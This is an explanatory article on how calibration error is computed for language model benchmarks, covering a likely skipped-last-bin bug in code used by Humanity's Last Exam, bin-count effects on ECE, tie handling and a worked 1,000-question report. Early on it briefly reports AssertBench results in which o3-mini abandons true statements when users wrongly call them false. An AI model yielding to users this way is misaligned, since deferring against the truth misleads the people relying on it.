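Many benchmarks for language models report the RMS calibration error with equal-count bins. Lee and Chowdhary (2025), in *AssertBench*, print their program in full. The benchmark tests whether models stick to a true statement when a user says it is false. The program works as follows:

1. It drops every answer that lacks a confidence or a grade.
2. It sorts the remaining answers by confidence, with no rule for ties.
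3. It divides the number of answers by 50 and rounds down to get the number of groups.
4. It cuts the sorted list into groups of 50 and extends the last group to the end of the list, so that it also takes the leftovers.
5. It goes through every group, including the last, and adds the squared gap times the group's share of the answers.
6. It takes the square root of the sum.

With 2,030 answers, for example, there are 40 groups, the last of which has 80 answers. The program follows the formula, apart from splitting ties. With groups of 50 and predictions near 0.8, a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.057. This is small compared with the effects in the paper, where o3-mini's error was about 68 percentage points higher when the user wrongly called a statement false than when the user rightly called it true.

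An older function in the Python library pytorch-ood (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*) credits code by Dan Hendrycks. It builds groups of 100 in the same way, but its loop skips the last one. The most confident answers therefore add nothing to the error, although they still count in the total by which the function divides. With 100 to 199 answers there is only one group, so the function returns 0, the score of a perfectly calibrated model.

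Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a widely used benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) ask models for a confidence between 0% and 100% and compute an RMS calibration error taken from Hendrycks's work. According to Scale Labs' leaderboard, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, its measure comes from the same work and uses the default settings. The leaderboard lists calibration errors from 20% to 89%.

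Published results make it possible to check whether HLE's program also skips the last group. Han and colleagues replaced the stated confidences with random numbers between 0 and 100 and calculated the error again. Random numbers are unrelated to whether an answer is right, so for a model with accuracy a, the expected squared error over all groups is (0.5 − a)² + 1/12, plus a little noise:

| Model | Accuracy | Published error with random confidence | Expected with all groups | Expected without the last group |
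|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 36% | 42% | 36–39% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 39% | 43% | 37–40% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 42% | 47% | 40–43% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 45% | 51% | 45–48% |

The last column is a range because the final group can hold 100 to 199 answers, depending on how many answers were graded. Random variation would change these figures by only about half a point. All four published errors are too low to have come from a program that counts every group, but they are consistent with one that skips the last group.

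The errors for the models' own confidences support the same conclusion. An RMS error over all groups can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. For o1 that gap was 85 points (93% mean confidence, 8.0% accuracy), but its published error was 83%. Ungraded questions might explain part of such a difference, but the two checks together are strong evidence that HLE's program stops one group early.

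The effect on HLE itself is small. If the gap were the same in every group, leaving out 100 of 2,500 answers would lower the score by 2%. The effect can be larger on smaller tests. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which tests automated proofs in theoretical computer science, applies HLE's released program to 398 answers in groups of 40. That makes nine groups, the last of which holds the 78 answers in which the model had the most confidence. If the program skips that group, it leaves out a fifth of the answers. A model with a gap of −0.4 on those 78 answers and no gap elsewhere would then score 0, although its RMS error should be 0.18.

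Scores by subject are the most vulnerable, because a program that skips the last group would report perfect calibration for any subject with 100 to 199 questions. UK Government BEIS's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a version of the benchmark for a public testing framework, lets users select a single subject. Its grading model also records a confidence of 100 whenever an answer doesn't state one, which adds to the ties at the top of the list.

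### When the number of bins changes the comparison

Ghosh and colleagues compared three confidence signals on the same 842 questions: the verbal label converted to a number, the output of a probe (a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations), and the agreement among ten sampled answers. They adjusted the signals on separate data before scoring them.

| Source of confidence | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Brier score |
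|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal label | 0.0366 | 0.0326 | 0.1713 |
| Probe | 0.0500 | 0.0338 | 0.1524 |
| Agreement among answers | 0.0704 | 0.0680 | 0.1465 |

With 15 bins, the verbal label looks clearly better calibrated than the probe. With 10 bins, the difference shrinks from 0.0134 to 0.0012.

Noise could explain most of this. With 842 questions, a perfectly calibrated probe would have an average ECE of up to about 0.041 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10. The adjusted verbal confidence stayed below 0.5 in nearly all combinations of model and task, so it could fill only about half of the bins, which lowers these limits to about 0.032 and 0.025. This narrower range gives the verbal confidence an advantage in ECE. The Brier score, which also rewards separating right answers from wrong ones, ranks the three sources in the reverse order.

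### What recent studies report

Studies of language models from 2026 use a variety of scores:

| Study | Score | Groups | Effect of tied confidences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Wang | ECE | 10 equal-width bins | None, but values can fall on edges |
| Ghosh and colleagues | ECE | 15 or 10 equal-width bins | None, but values can fall on edges |
| *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) | RMS error | 20 equal-width bins | None, but values can fall on edges |
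| *TCSAlgBench* | RMS error | Equal-count, 40 answers each | Arbitrary splits |
| Moore and colleagues | Sweep | Equal-count, number set by the data | Arbitrary splits, which can stop the sweep |
| *ConfidenceBench* (2026) | Brier score | None | None |

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* uses equal-width bins for its RMS error but credits the score to HLE, which uses equal-count groups. The TorchMetrics library, as documented in *calibration error*, also uses equal-width bins for a score with this name. RMS figures from different papers can therefore be compared only if the papers also state their bins.

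The sweep, which increases the number of equal-count bins until accuracy falls from one bin to the next, handles tied values poorly. If 68% of answers have a stated confidence of 100%, the upper two of three bins contain only those answers. Accuracy then falls between these two bins about half the time because of how the ties were ordered, and the sweep stops at two bins. Smooth ECE, which spreads each error over nearby confidences, gives the same result for any order of the ties. But its smoothing can be wider than the 5 percentage points between neighboring round numbers, so opposite errors at 90% and 95% can largely cancel.

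### A worked report for 1,000 questions

Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions and states one of seven confidences:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 200 | 184 | 0.92 | −0.08 | 0.0160 |
| 0.95 | 350 | 308 | 0.88 | −0.07 | 0.0245 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 166 | 0.83 | −0.07 | 0.0140 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 75 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.0050 |
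| 0.70 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | +0.05 | 0.0030 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.0040 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 34 | 0.68 | +0.18 | 0.0090 |
| All | 1,000 | 840 | 0.84 | −0.0435 | 0.0755 |

**Overall gap.** The model's mean confidence is 0.8835 and its accuracy is 0.84, so it overstates its accuracy by 4.35 percentage points on average. The standard deviation of Y − Z is 0.366, which gives a standard error of 0.366/√1,000 = 0.0116 and a 95% interval for the mean of Y − Z from −0.066 to −0.021. The overconfidence is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

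Grouping answers by stated value gives a binned L1 score of 0.0755. Ten equal-width bins give the same score because no two values with opposite gaps share a bin. Ten equal-count bins give about 0.071 if the right answers are spread evenly among the ties, and smooth ECE is also about 0.071. The RMS error is 0.080 with one group per value and 0.077 with equal-count groups of 100, or 0.073 if the program skips the last of those groups.

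A perfectly calibrated model that stated the same confidences would have an average L1 score of 0.018 and would score above about 0.028 only one time in 20. The observed score of 0.0755 is far higher. The answers with a stated confidence of 1.00 are evidence of miscalibration on their own, since a calibrated model would get them all right and this model got 16 wrong.

Resampling the questions can give an interval for the score, but the added noise tends to push the interval upward. For example, Ghosh and colleagues report a pooled ECE of 0.0356 for verbal confidence, with an interval from 0.024 to 0.061, which extends about twice as far above the estimate as below it. In the worked example, most gaps are large compared with their noise, so Kumar and colleagues' correction for absolute gaps lowers the score only to about 0.074. The corrected score has a standard error of about 0.011, so an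 approximate interval is 0.052 to 0.096.

The stated confidences have a Brier score of 0.1356, slightly worse than the 0.1344 that stating 0.84 for every question would have given.

**Scores by subject.** *ConfidenceBench* found severe overconfidence on spatial and word-lookup questions, but its best-calibrated models were modestly underconfident on questions that no one can answer. A binned score for each subject is rarely informative on a test of this size. For a subject with 100 questions and the same mix of confidences, a calibrated model would average 0.057, three times the figure for the whole test. The mean gap needs far fewer questions. If the answers in each subject vary as much as those in the whole test, the results might look like this:

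| Subject | Questions | Mean gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 400 | −0.020 | −0.056 to +0.016 |
| History | 300 | −0.050 | −0.091 to −0.009 |
| Law | 200 | −0.090 | −0.141 to −0.039 |
| Mathematics | 100 | −0.025 | −0.097 to +0.047 |

The model is overconfident in law and probably in history. The interval for mathematics is too wide to show whether the model is well calibrated there. It is not even clear that the model does better in mathematics than in law, because the difference of 0.065 between the two subjects has a margin of error of about 0.088. With 20 subjects instead of four, a perfectly calibrated model would have about one interval that excludes zero by chance, so an analyst who checks many subjects needs wider intervals.
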